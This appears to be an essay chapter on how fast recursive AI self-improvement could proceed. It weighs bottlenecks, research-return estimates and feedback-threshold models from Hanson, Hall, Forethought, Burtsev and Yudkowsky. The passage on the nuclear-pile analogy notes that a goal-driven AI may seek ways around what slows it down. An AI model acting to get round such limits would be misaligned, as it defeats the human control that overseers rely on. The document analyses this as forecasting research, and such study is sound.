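People should need to do less checking as AI becomes more reliable, but at first checking can cancel much of the speed-up. Suppose that in the 100-day project, checking the AI's work takes people a fifth as long as doing that work themselves. That adds 16 days, so the project takes 44 days instead of 28, and the speed-up falls from 3.6 to 2.3. An AI can be very capable and still need this much checking. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes this point in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an exchange with Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI. They discuss his group's attempt to measure reliability separately from capability. He had seen no sign that developers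 could solve the reliability problem just by using more computing power. AI can also check AI's work, but two copies of one model may miss the same mistake.

Research judgement is the ability to tell which experiments are worth running and what their results mean. The limit that human judgement places on progress shrinks as AI improves, and disappears once AI judges better than its builders do. By definition, a high-infrahuman system has not reached that point. It may be able to reject bad ideas or suggest good ones, but the laboratory still depends on a fairly small number of people for the most important decisions, and they can think only so fast.

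Experiments take time to run even when nobody has to work on them. If the 100-day project also includes 20 days of waiting for training runs, the total falls from 120 days to 48, a speed-up of only 2.5 times. A better AI could reduce the number of runs by choosing them well and wasting fewer on faulty code. It could also shorten each run by inventing a more efficient training method. But laboratories tend to use such savings to train larger models, so the wait may not get any shorter.

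Computing power is the hardest limit to raise, because adding more requires more chips, buildings and electricity. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* uses it to estimate the shortest time in which an AI could improve itself. ("Foom" is slang for an extremely fast takeoff.) In the paper's account, each round of improvement requires a better design and then a new training run. The paper estimates that the world has under a million high-end AI chips, which together can perform about 10²⁶ operations a day, and assumes that training a human-level AI takes between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations. If the higher figure is right and the next level needs ten times as many operations, the next round would take more than a week even with every chip in the world, and new chips take months or years to arrive.

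These figures date from the time of GPT-4, and both the stock of chips and the size of training runs have grown a great deal since. They also depend on each level needing ten times the computing power of the last, but an AI good at finding more efficient methods might need less. The estimate is better evidence against a takeoff within hours than against one within a year.

Narayanan argues that the need to learn from real use also limits progress. An AI that books travel or runs errands has to encounter real difficulties before it can learn to handle them, and customers may not want it to practise on them. He thinks much of this learning has to happen inside real organisations, at the speed they work. Cotra replies that training on games, code and other simulated tasks might transfer to the outside world, and Narayanan agrees that strong transfer would count against his view.

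This limit seems weaker for AI research than for most other work. A laboratory's own researchers can be the first users, the results stay inside the company, and a failed experiment usually wastes money and time but harms no customers. Cotra worries that companies will use AI almost exclusively for further AI research, so that the rest of the world sees little change until late. In that case, the limit could delay AI's effect on the economy much more than it delays progress in AI.

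### Hanson on small innovations

These limits would matter less if one great discovery could replace years of ordinary work. The economist Robin Hanson thinks this is unlikely because most progress is the sum of many small improvements. He defended this view against Yudkowsky in 2008 blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Hanson imagines a company called UberTool, whose tools are good for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself, use each generation of tools to make the next, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. Hanson grants that tools help improve other tools, and that a set of them sometimes improves especially fast. But he counts at most three such episodes in human history that were long and influential enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. He asks what it would take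 to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of starting another.

Hanson's test case is Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. Engelbart led a skilled team with this aim, and in 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. If a few key insights were enough, the team should have pulled far ahead of others, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools do not seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubts that seeing modern software would have helped the team much, because good tools also require "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them.

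Hanson has applied the same argument directly to AI. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's description of the scenario he doubts, in which a small team finds one big innovation in AI software and quickly pulls ahead of the world. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson calls such a sudden local takeoff unlikely because innovation is rarely so "lumpy", or concentrated in such large pieces. He told the research group AI Impacts that the literature on innovation supports him, as do citation counts, which don't look lumpy in any academic field. The group's summary, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, adds that a few bigger innovations do occur. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?*, Hanson proposes a test that could change his mind, which is to check whether citations in recent machine-learning research are unusually concentrated on a few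 papers.

That would be a fair test of how researchers assign credit, but a weaker one of what improves AI. A paper can get thousands of citations for a convenient dataset, while a company keeps a more valuable training method secret.

Yudkowsky replied to the Engelbart example that what matters most is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. He thinks this helps explain why human brains came to dominate the world and Engelbart's team did not. Under his 2002 distinction, Engelbart's team was engaged in weak self-improvement, because its tools did not change the engineers' brains. His reply is strongest for an AI that does most of the improving. A laboratory where people still supply most of the good ideas is more like Engelbart's team.

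Hanson's argument is much stronger against a sudden breakthrough by a small team than against rapid progress by a large laboratory with many AI workers. If progress consists of thousands of small insights, an AI that has only small insights may be very useful, provided it produces them cheaply and in great numbers. Each insight would still need testing, however, so limits on experiments and computing power would continue to constrain progress.

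### Hall on why self-improving programs stalled

J. Storrs Hall came to a similar conclusion from the history of AI. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007), based on a chapter of *Beyond AI*, examines what some researchers call the bootstrap fallacy, the idea that a program could improve itself without limit. They call it a fallacy because every attempt had failed. Programs that learned from experience could not learn outside a field their makers had chosen, and general programs gained new abilities only when someone programmed them. Eurisko and its predecessor AM came closest to what researchers wanted, but both stalled after a promising start. Genetic programming, which evolves programs by trial and error, later reached a similar limit.

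Hall asks whether a mind above some level of ability can go on learning without limit. He calls this universality. Chimpanzees are clearly below that level, since they will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI. People might be below it too, because an individual's understanding of the world tends to settle in adulthood and no one has ever experienced runaway self-improvement.

Hall takes science as evidence that universality is possible. Individual scientists are limited by their memory and lifespan, and often become set in their ways, but the scientific community has no obvious limit to what it can learn. Its members have different biases, and sooner or later someone has the right bias for the problem at hand. He argues that anyone who could build a human-level AI could also build a community of them.

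Hall therefore thinks unlimited self-improvement would require a community of AIs as able as research scientists, whom he takes to be about 1% of the population. An AI of average human intelligence running at high speed might simply get a lot of work done. Hall adds that engineers need years to turn even a complete theory into working software, and that early versions would be slow and full of bugs. For these reasons he expected any takeoff to be slower than many people imagined.

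Parts of Hall's argument are now outdated. He predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", but programming was one of the first skilled jobs AI could do well. He also assumed that running one human-level AI would take one of the world's top supercomputers, so a whole community of such AIs seemed remote. Today a company can run thousands of copies of a model as soon as it has trained one.

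In Hall's account, a scientific community succeeds because its members are biased in different ways. Thousands of copies of one model lack this variety because they share the same training, and they may all overlook the same possibility. Developers can give the copies different instructions or use several models, but how far that makes up for this is an open question. Hall also requires the AIs to reach the level of research scientists, which a high-infrahuman system has not yet done in the field of AI.

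### Can AI get round the bottlenecks?

The most detailed recent argument about these limits concerns *AI 2027*, the forecast that Newman criticised. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors published it in April 2025. They estimated that the AI tools of the time made AI research only 1.03 to 1.3 times faster. In their model, the speed-up rises to 5 times for a "superhuman coder", 25 times for a "superhuman AI researcher", 250 times for a "superintelligent AI researcher" and 2,000 times for a general superintelligence. With speed-ups this large, the model fits more than a century of human research into a few years.

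By Amdahl's law, a fivefold speed-up requires automating at least 80% of the work. A 25-fold speed-up requires 96%, a 250-fold one 99.6%, and a 2,000-fold one 99.95%, which leaves people at most about one hour of work in every 2,000. Newman objected that speed-ups of this size are impossible if AI cannot accelerate even a minor job, and that in practice Amdahl's law often starts to matter at a factor of two.

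The forecasters had already answered an objection of this kind. They imagined an AI that is very good at choosing experiments but worse than people at carrying them out. If carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and gets no faster, Amdahl's law allows at most a twofold speed-up. But if the AI also chooses much more informative experiments, progress could more than double. This is a sound criticism of using Amdahl's law on its own, because the law applies to a fixed amount of work, and a better researcher may find a way to need less of it.

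Newman replied that developing AI involves many kinds of work, and that better choices in one cannot make up for delays in all the others. He added that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill, which AI will probably acquire long after it can carry them out. The second point matters more for the high-infrahuman range. The forecasters imagine an AI that already surpasses people at judgement, which a high-infrahuman system most likely lacks. Such a system is more likely to be good at carrying out experiments and mediocre at choosing them, so it could do little to offset delays by choosing better experiments. People can still use the time that AI saves them to choose more carefully, which may help a good deal.

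One commenter on Newman's essay guessed that judgement above human level could make experiments more than 100 times as useful for the same computing power. The commenter reasoned that the median employee at an AI company is probably ten times worse at using computing power than the best one, so an AI that surpassed the best employee by two such tenfold gaps would be 100 times better than that employee. This extrapolates from a guess, and the commenter acknowledged that it looked aggressive. There may also be a limit to how much anyone can learn from one training run.

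The same discussion included a thought experiment about a company with as much computing power as OpenAI but only 300 researchers, all of them mediocre and thinking 100 times more slowly. It would surely make much slower progress. If worse and slower researchers would hold the company back that much, the argument goes, better and faster ones should speed it up by a comparable amount.

Amdahl's law gives a reason to doubt this symmetry. Suppose researchers spend half of a project's time working and the other half waiting for computers. Making the researchers 100 times slower makes the project about 50 times slower, but making them 100 times faster makes it only about twice as fast. The slow company would struggle whether or not the fast one could progress much faster, so the example does little to settle the dispute.

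One commenter suggested instead reorganising the work to avoid slow steps. People built aeroplanes using only methods that gave results within years, rather than waiting millions of years for evolution to produce a bigger bird. In the same way, an AI might avoid experiments that take months, test its ideas on very small models, and train a large one only once or twice at the end. Newman answered that tests on small models may reveal some improvements and miss others, and that building a new model takes more than a new algorithm. He also doubted that the uneven AI systems of 2025 could plan around their own weaknesses. The commenter replied that getting around an obstacle need not take much sophistication, since even evolution does it by trying something else.

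Both views could be right at different stages. A laboratory can reorganise its work without help from AI, but cheap AI labour would give it good reason to do so, for example by running many more small experiments than people had time to set up. Whether this is enough depends on how well results from small models hold for large ones, which has to be tested.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that the milestones in *AI 2027* already assume there are no weak points, since a "superhuman AI researcher" has to outperform human researchers at every task that would otherwise hold up the work. In a follow-up post, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman agreed and withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after AI reached each milestone. But he thought he might now expect the milestones themselves to take longer to reach, because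 they required much more than he had supposed.

Once AI can do every part of the research at least as well as people, no slow human step remains, and only experiments and computing power limit progress. The jobs that AI does badly are therefore a reason to expect it to spend longer in the high-infrahuman range, but not a reason to expect slow progress afterwards.

How much longer depends on how unevenly AI's abilities develop. Lifland expects less unevenness than Newman. Automatic checks help AI learn to code, but Lifland points out that they work much less well for a coding project that takes months, in which the goals may be vague and the intermediate steps hard to check. An AI that could handle such projects would probably have learned to cope with other vague work as well, so it may not master coding as far ahead of other skills as many people assume. On this view, the last parts of AI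 research become automatable at about the same time, and the automation share rises quickly from a moderate level to nearly 1. If Newman is right, a few jobs that are hard to automate could keep the share at 0.9 or 0.95 for years.

Newman suggests that the bottlenecks are probably easing if AI provides at least a modest speed-up in a steadily growing range of research tasks. By this test, they are not easing if the speed-ups are large but confined to the same few tasks, and people still have to supervise the AI as closely as before.

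## When self-improvement would sustain itself

If the bottlenecks keep easing, AI may eventually reach the feedback threshold, the point at which each improvement it makes to itself leads to enough further improvement to keep the process going without people. Whether a high-infrahuman system could reach this threshold depends on how much each improvement helps with the next and how quickly new improvements become harder to find.

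### The ladder and the dominoes

In 2002 Yudkowsky described the threshold with two images. In the first, an AI on a ladder can see some possible improvements from each rung. If making all of them lifts it to the next rung, it sees new ones and keeps climbing. If not, it stays where it is until its programmers lift it. In the second, tipping one domino in a row may knock over no others, a few, or the whole row, depending on how they are placed. Judging an improvement therefore requires counting the further improvements it leads to.

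The dominoes translate easily into arithmetic. Suppose that each improvement triggers *k* more on average, and that each of those triggers *k* more in turn. One improvement then yields a total of:

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

To see why, call the total *T*. It consists of the original improvement plus *k* others, each of which starts a chain with an average total of *T*. So *T* = 1 + *kT*, which gives *T* = 1/(1 − *k*). The total is 2 at *k* = 0.5, 10 at *k* = 0.9 and 1,000 at *k* = 0.999. If *k* is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

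A laboratory with *k* = 0.9 would make ten times as much progress as its people's improvements would produce on their own, but progress would soon stop if they left. Even at *k* = 0.999, people would have to keep starting new chains of improvements. The formula resembles the one for the maximum speed-up from partial automation, but *k* is not the share of work that is automated. An AI that does 90% of a laboratory's routine work could have a *k* close to zero if its work never makes the next AI better at research.

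### The comparison with a nuclear pile

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* compares this process with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. Here *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. On 2 December 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile six inches at a time. After each step, the neutron level rose and then levelled off, as the formula predicts for a *k* below 1. Then Fermi had the rod drawn out another twelve inches, and the level kept rising, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

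At that point *k* was 1.0006. The rise was slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons appear after a delay, when the products of the split atoms decay further. The immediate neutrons alone gave a *k* of 0.9946, so the late ones limited how fast the reaction could grow. If the immediate neutrons alone had given 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same *k* can therefore produce a manageable rise or a disaster, depending on how long each round takes.

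In AI, the delay is the time before an improvement can help produce the next one. New chip factories take years, a large training run takes months, and a change to the software around a model may take minutes. Yudkowsky's scenario for an intelligence explosion needs the fast routes alone, such as rewriting software or getting hold of more existing computers, to produce a *k* well above 1. He calls a *k* below 1 an "intelligence fizzle" and a *k* just above 1 "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually speeds up the whole economy. He takes the latter to be roughly Hanson's view.

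Yudkowsky says he is not arguing from the analogy, and he mentions one way it fails. An AI with a goal may look for a way around whatever is slowing it down, whereas uranium bricks don't try to push a control rod back out. The LessWrong essay *Why AI may not foom* adds two objections. The pile is no guide to how long a round of self-improvement takes. And an AI that ran out of quick insights could probably fall back on a slower, more exhaustive search, so its progress would slow down, whereas a chain of neutrons would die out.

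The analogy also leaves out rising difficulty. Fermi's uranium atoms were no harder to split at the end of the run than at the beginning, but researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. The argument for a fizzle assumes an extreme case, in which gains grow only as the logarithm of effort. An AI that spent 1,000 units of thought on improving itself would gain about 6.91 units. If it spent those on improving itself too, its total gain would rise only to about 6.915. Almost nobody expects returns in AI research to be that poor, but the example shows that *k* can change as an AI improves itself. It falls as the remaining improvements get harder and rises as the AI gets better at finding them.

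### Research returns and doubling times

To weigh these two effects, *Why AI may not foom* sorts all possible improvements by how much they achieve for the effort and divides them into tiers, each of which doubles the quality of the software. If each tier takes twice as much work as the one before, an AI that does its own research improves at a steady rate, because it also works twice as fast after each tier. Progress slows down if the work more than doubles from tier to tier and speeds up if it less than doubles.

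The research organisation Forethought later put numbers on this idea in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which considers what would happen if AI took over all of AI R&D while computing power stayed fixed. In its opening toy example, one AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same computers can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, two AIs need three months for the first and four AIs need four and a half months for the second, so each doubling takes longer than the last and progress peters out. If the second doubling takes only three papers, two AIs finish it in a month and a half. If each later doubling also needs 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the doublings keep getting shorter, and all of them together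 take just eight months.

The general model uses a single number, *r*, which is how many times software quality doubles each time the cumulative amount of research doubles. If *S* is software quality and *R* is all the research done so far, then *S* is proportional to *R* to the power *r*. The effect on doubling times follows in three steps:

1. To double *S*, researchers have to multiply *R* by 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last.
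2. Under full automation with fixed computing power, the amount of research done per month is proportional to *S*, so it is twice as large during each doubling as during the last.
3. The time for each doubling therefore changes by the factor 2^(1/*r*)/2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1).

| *r* | Research needed, compared with the last doubling | Time needed, compared with the last doubling | Fifth doubling, if the first takes 30 days |
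|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 1.35 times | 98 days |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 30 days |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | 19 days |
| 3 | 1.26 times | 0.63 times | 5 days |

So progress speeds up when *r* is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1, but it can still be fast below 1. At *r* = 0.7, software would improve about 32-fold in the first ten months. At exactly 1, it would improve more than 4,000-fold in a year without any acceleration. At *r* = 1.2, the doubling times add up to only about nine months, after which the formula gives infinite quality, which no real process reaches. Forethought expects *r* to fall as software approaches the physical limits of the hardware, reaching zero at those limits, but sees no reason to think that the limits are just above the first AI able to do all AI research.

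How long the first doubling takes matters as much as *r*, and estimates range from months to decades. *Why AI may not foom* imagines an AI that matches the world's AI researchers in 2080, after 80 years of their work. If the AI only keeps up their pace and *r* is 1, it needs more than fifty years to double its own quality. Forethought guesses that the first doubling would take a month or two. It estimates that software efficiency now doubles about every six months, and argues that a company that can train a leading model can also run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and soon millions. Research labour would then jump far above its present level as soon as the copies could do the work.

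Forethought itself gives a reason to doubt such a large jump at the start. The first AI to match experts might need thousands of seconds of computation to do what an expert does in one second of thought, so ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Efficiency gains would then reduce the computation needed, so the jump would still come, but later and less suddenly.

### Forethought's estimate of *r*

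Researchers can estimate *r* before AI does any of the work by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research behind it has grown. One analysis of algorithms in general found a median efficiency gain of about 28% a year on problems with large datasets. American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28% by 7% gives an *r* of 4, an estimate Forethought says to treat with extra caution.

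Epoch AI's estimates for particular fields are more careful. For image recognition, Epoch found a median of 1.4, with a 5th-to-95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (finding the best solution under a set of linear constraints), 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing AI learns from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles called satisfiability problems. Forethought gives the most weight to image recognition because it is the closest of these fields to today's leading AI. It adds that preliminary work at Epoch suggested a value at least as high for language models.

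These figures mostly measure how much computing power it takes to reach a fixed level of performance, and Forethought thinks they leave out two kinds of progress. The first is gains from fine-tuning, prompting and supporting software, which combine with gains from better training. The second is new abilities, which matter more than doing old tasks with less computing power. Forethought allows up to a factor of two for each, which brings its best guess to about 1 to 4. It then lowers the guess to about 0.5 to 2 because the historical gains came while computing power was growing fast. Some of those gains may have depended on larger experiments, or on algorithms that help only at a scale nobody could try before.

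The final range includes values above and below 1. At the bottom, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at the top, about 30% less time. The measurements also use the number of researchers to represent research effort, but a thousand newcomers to a fashionable field may do less than the hundred people already there. If average quality fell as the field grew, research effort grew more slowly than the headcount, and the true *r* is higher than the estimate. The two upward adjustments and the one downward are large and rest on judgement. The evidence makes accelerating progress after full automation a serious possibility but can't show that such acceleration is likely.

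Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion "at least decently likely" if nobody intervenes. A follow-up paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimates about a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years' worth of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten years' worth. It describes its model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and expresses little confidence in the specific numbers.

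### While people still do much of the research

The calculation so far assumes that AI does all the research. In the high-infrahuman range people do most of it, and their labour doesn't double when the software does. The model can cover this case if total research labour is a constant human part plus an AI part proportional to *S*. Let human labour be 1, and let AI labour start at 10% of that. After *n* doublings of software quality, the total is:

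research labour = 1 + 0.1 × 2ⁿ

The two parts are equal when 2ⁿ = 10, or after about 3.3 doublings. At one doubling every six months, that would take about 20 months.

But the pace would not hold if AI were the only thing growing. The first doubling raises total labour from 1.1 to 1.2, a gain of 9%. With *r* = 1.2, the next doubling needs 78% more research than the last, so progress slows sharply even though *r* is above 1. The next table shows how long a doubling would take at the current pace, relative to the starting pace, for three values of *r*.

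| Doublings so far | AI's share of research labour | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 29% | 5.7 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 3.3 | 50% | 15 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 86% | 57 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 96% | 114 | 4.2 | 0.7 |

With *r* = 1.2, doublings become nearly five times slower before they start to speed up, which happens only when AI supplies about five-sixths of the labour. Someone watching the first five doublings would conclude that self-improvement was coming to a stop. In practice the slowdown might not be visible, because laboratories have also been adding people and chips. Those additions would make it just as hard for outsiders to tell when the feedback had become strong enough to continue without them.

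Progress speeds up only if AI's share of research labour is greater than 1/*r*. This is because each 1% rise in software quality makes further progress about 1/*r* percent harder, while increasing research labour by 1% multiplied by AI's share of it. The share has to exceed 83% at *r* = 1.2, 71% at *r* = 1.4 and 50% at *r* = 2. If *r* is 1 or less, no share is enough.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general condition. It uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1%. Better algorithms may directly make further algorithms easier or harder to discover, and they also make AI better at discovering them. Progress accelerates by itself if the elasticities for these two effects add up to more than 1. In the mixed model above, the direct effect is 1 − 1/*r* and the effect through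 AI is AI's share of the labour. With *r* = 1.4 and a share of 50%, the sum is 0.29 + 0.5 = 0.79, which is too low. With a share of 80%, it is 1.09.

Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" to mean that AI progress can speed up without any growth in human labour or computing power, even if people are still doing essential work. Full automation doesn't guarantee this, because an AI that did all the research could still run into steep diminishing returns. In September 2026 they judged that the feedback was probably still too weak for this, though getting stronger.

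### When AI labour cannot replace human labour

The mixed model treats a unit of AI labour and a unit of human labour as interchangeable. If all the people left at the start, when AI did one-eleventh of the work, research would therefore continue at one-eleventh of the pace. It would then speed up by itself if *r* were above 1. In that case, even a weak AI would already have passed the feedback threshold, though its progress would be slow, which is hard to believe of a system that cannot tell a good experiment from a bad one.

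*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects to adding up research labour in this way. If labour were interchangeable, enough first-year computer science students would be better at AI research than Alec Radford, one of the best-known researchers in the field. Ten thousand students would run more experiments than he could, but they might never have the idea that made the experiments worth running. The paper therefore separates two ways AI progress feeds back into research. Greater efficiency lets a laboratory run more copies of an AI, and greater capability lets each copy do work that no number of weaker ones could.

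The distinction is especially important in the high-infrahuman range. A laboratory can make a high-infrahuman system cheaper and run ten times as many copies, but if people still have to choose the experiments, the extra copies sit idle until someone gives them instructions. By the speed-up formula, when AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast as people, doubling its speed raises the overall pace by only 17%. Keeping doublings from slowing down would then require an *r* of about 4.5. If the AI is already a hundred times as fast, another doubling adds just 2%, and no plausible *r* would be enough. AI's contribution would still look enormous when measured in hours or lines of code, but making it faster would barely speed up the next round of improvement.

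With a human bottleneck, more AI labour of the same kind weakens the feedback, whereas in the mixed model the feedback strengthens as AI does more of the work. The feedback recovers only when the AI learns to do the remaining jobs, so gains in capability bring a laboratory closer to the threshold, while gains in efficiency alone may not.

Computing power can be a bottleneck in the same way. The answer in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) depends on whether research labour and computing power are gross complements, meaning that neither can easily replace the other. If they are, self-improvement dies out even if AI researchers keep multiplying, because they all have to share the same computers for their experiments. If clever design can replace large experiments, self-improvement may continue.

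Forethought gives reasons to think it can, since better-designed experiments that need less computing power would allow more research on a fixed stock of chips. It also points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. That is strong evidence that small runs can predict how well a known method will perform when scaled up, but weaker evidence that they can reveal which new methods will work at full size, which is what Newman doubts.

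Training also takes time. Forethought answers that laboratories could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. A 30-fold gain, for example, could cut a two-month run to three weeks and still leave a factor of ten for training a more powerful model. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion without preventing it. This seems right for a process that continues for many rounds, but a delay of several months in each of the first few rounds would matter a lot to anyone hoping to respond.

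Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, brings these limits together in one number, modelled on the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R = χ*a*/σ

Here *a* is how strongly better AI could raise research productivity, χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, review and deployment, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. Small improvements build on one another when R is above 1 and fade when it is below 1. In the mixed model, σ is 1/*r* and *a* is AI's share of the labour. If *r* is 1.4 and AI does 90% of the labour, R is 1.26 when the whole gain survives. If only 70% survives, because people cannot check the AI's results fast enough or because many of the results are wrong, R falls to 0.88. R can therefore be above 1 in one laboratory and below 1 in another that uses the same AI.

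Burtsev's model also limits the speed of self-improvement. However much research a laboratory does, an improvement cannot lead to better research until a new system is ready. At best, its effect grows by a factor of R in each development cycle. With R = 1.26 and a six-month cycle, the effect takes three cycles, or a year and a half, to double. The feedback would be self-sustaining but slow enough to be mistaken for ordinary progress, so, as with the delayed neutrons, crossing the threshold might go unnoticed at the time.

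Laboratories also learn from one another. Suppose an improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at the other. Improvement would not sustain itself at either laboratory alone, but together they have an R of 1.1. Secrecy could therefore keep an industry's R below 1 when sharing results would raise it above 1. Even after R passes 1, it can fall back below 1 because σ rises as an approach to AI nears its limits, and it can stay there until someone finds a new approach.

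### Where the threshold lies relative to human level

By definition, people contribute most of the improvement in the high-infrahuman range. If that means AI supplies less than half the research labour, the mixed model puts the turning point inside the range only if *r* is above 2. Forethought's estimate of *r* for fixed computing power goes no higher than 2. On these numbers, a high-infrahuman system would not set off accelerating progress by itself, and bottlenecks make it harder still. But the estimate is rough, and AI might well supply more than half the labour while each copy was still a worse researcher than a person. The turning point could then come before AI reached human-level skill.

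I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion beginning with a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Yudkowsky (2013) argues that such a machine would be sufficient but is much more than necessary. An AI good enough at building AI could start an explosion even if it were poor at other things, such as charming people.

Yudkowsky looks to natural selection for a lower limit. It has no foresight and cannot write a computer science paper, but it produced human intelligence through an immense search. One naive estimate puts that search at 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms, and it was possibly far larger if most planets with life never produce intelligence. Human engineers search far fewer designs and choose them far better. When he wrote, neither engineers nor existing algorithms had set off an intelligence explosion. That leaves a wide range for an AI less intelligent than computer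 scientists but much more efficient than evolution. Such an AI might make worse improvements than people do, but many more of them. It could also use each improvement immediately, whereas evolution could not use the brain of *Homo erectus* to design its successor.

Self-improvement may also be unable to sustain itself below human level. Yudkowsky says that mice would hardly do better than chance at modifying mice. If AI design is like that, an AI less capable than a competent computer scientist would contribute very little by itself, and people would have to keep improving it until it reached that level. The threshold would then be at about par-human ability in AI research, just above the high-infrahuman range. Today's systems already do better than the mice, since they write working code for training new models. Whether self-improvement can sustain itself below human level depends on whether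 they can also find enough improvements that their builders would have missed, which is harder to judge.

To set an upper limit on the threshold, Yudkowsky imagined an AI equal to the mathematician John von Neumann, running at high speed in many parallel copies and working on AI. He argued that if this AI could not build something better than itself, neither could people. His median guess for the threshold was well above an improved optimizing compiler and significantly below the fast, parallel von Neumann, though he said the guess came mostly from ignorance. He applied the same upper limit to the point at which an explosion becomes "prompt-supercritical", meaning that the fast routes alone are enough to drive it. That limit is less certain for AI that improves mainly through new training runs, because thinking faster doesn't by itself shorten a run.

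Yudkowsky offered a rule for how worried to be about the occasional new system that combines more intelligence with more search than any before it. None had yet started an intelligence explosion, so he put the chance that the next one would at much less than 50%, but he thought it much more likely that some later one would. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, puts the chance that the next attempt succeeds at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* failures, or about 5% after twenty. But the formula assumes that every attempt is equally likely to succeed. If each new model is closer to the threshold than the last, a long run of failures is much less reassuring than the formula implies.

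In 2002 Yudkowsky wrote that "we have no idea" where the point of open-ended self-improvement lies. By 2021 he thought that it should not be very far above human level and might be below it. He thought von Neumann could very likely improve himself to superintelligence if he could think some thoughts at great speed, read his own source code and experiment on copies of himself. Somewhat less able people might manage it too, and an AI made of parts that are easier to test separately could start from a lower level still. He was confident only about minds well above von Neumann, and less sure at each lower level.

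The claim about minds well above von Neumann is the strongest of these, though it still depends on returns not collapsing and computing power not running out. Yudkowsky was expressing uncertainty when he said the threshold might be below human level. The advantage of separately testable parts also doesn't apply well to today's neural networks.

In the same exchange, Yudkowsky and the investor Jaan Tallinn settled on three terms for the possible course of AI. The "edge" is the threshold, and the "fall" is the runaway improvement beyond it. A "slide" is a period in which performance rises greatly just because developers use more of some input, such as parallel computation or training time. Yudkowsky was sure that a long enough slide would lead to the edge, but his theory gave him little basis for predicting how fast a slide would be, or whether it would reach the edge before it stopped. He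 also expected methods that scale easily to produce striking results first, which would make them the most likely to cross the edge.

A slide needs no feedback from AI to AI. A developer that found a method that kept improving with more computing power could take a system through the whole high-infrahuman range in a year while *k* remained close to zero. Progress would be very fast, but it would slow down if people stopped buying chips and starting new training runs.

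## The argument that AI will not stay at human level for long

Neither a slide nor self-improvement has an obvious reason to end just as AI matches a person. Yudkowsky built an argument on this in 2002, after noticing that AI researchers and evolutionary psychologists treated human intelligence very differently. AI researchers avoided discussing human-level machines because earlier claims to have reached that level had fallen short. Evolutionary psychologists had learned to distrust any theory that gave humanity a special place. Yudkowsky thought both groups could be right, since general intelligence might be extremely hard to build and there might still be no reason for AI to stop at human level once somebody had built it.

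### Why a halt at human level would be a coincidence

The argument has four steps:

1. Human intelligence is not a natural limit. *Homo sapiens* has existed for a short time compared with *Homo erectus*, and nothing indicates that evolution had run out of improvements. People find themselves at this level because it was the first that let culture grow quickly and produce scientists.
2. Even if evolution had reached a limit, it would be a limit on natural selection working with neurons. Engineers working with chips use different methods and materials, so their limit would probably be somewhere else.
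3. AI can improve in many ways. To reach human level and then stay there for long, it would have to run out of all of them at once, at exactly the level of *Homo sapiens*.
4. Nobody knows of a cause that would bring this about, so it would be too great a coincidence to expect.

The first step relies on a selection effect. The first species intelligent enough to ask how high intelligence can go will be close to the minimum needed to ask, whatever the maximum is. Human history is therefore evidence about the minimum intelligence needed for science, but it is almost no evidence about the maximum possible.

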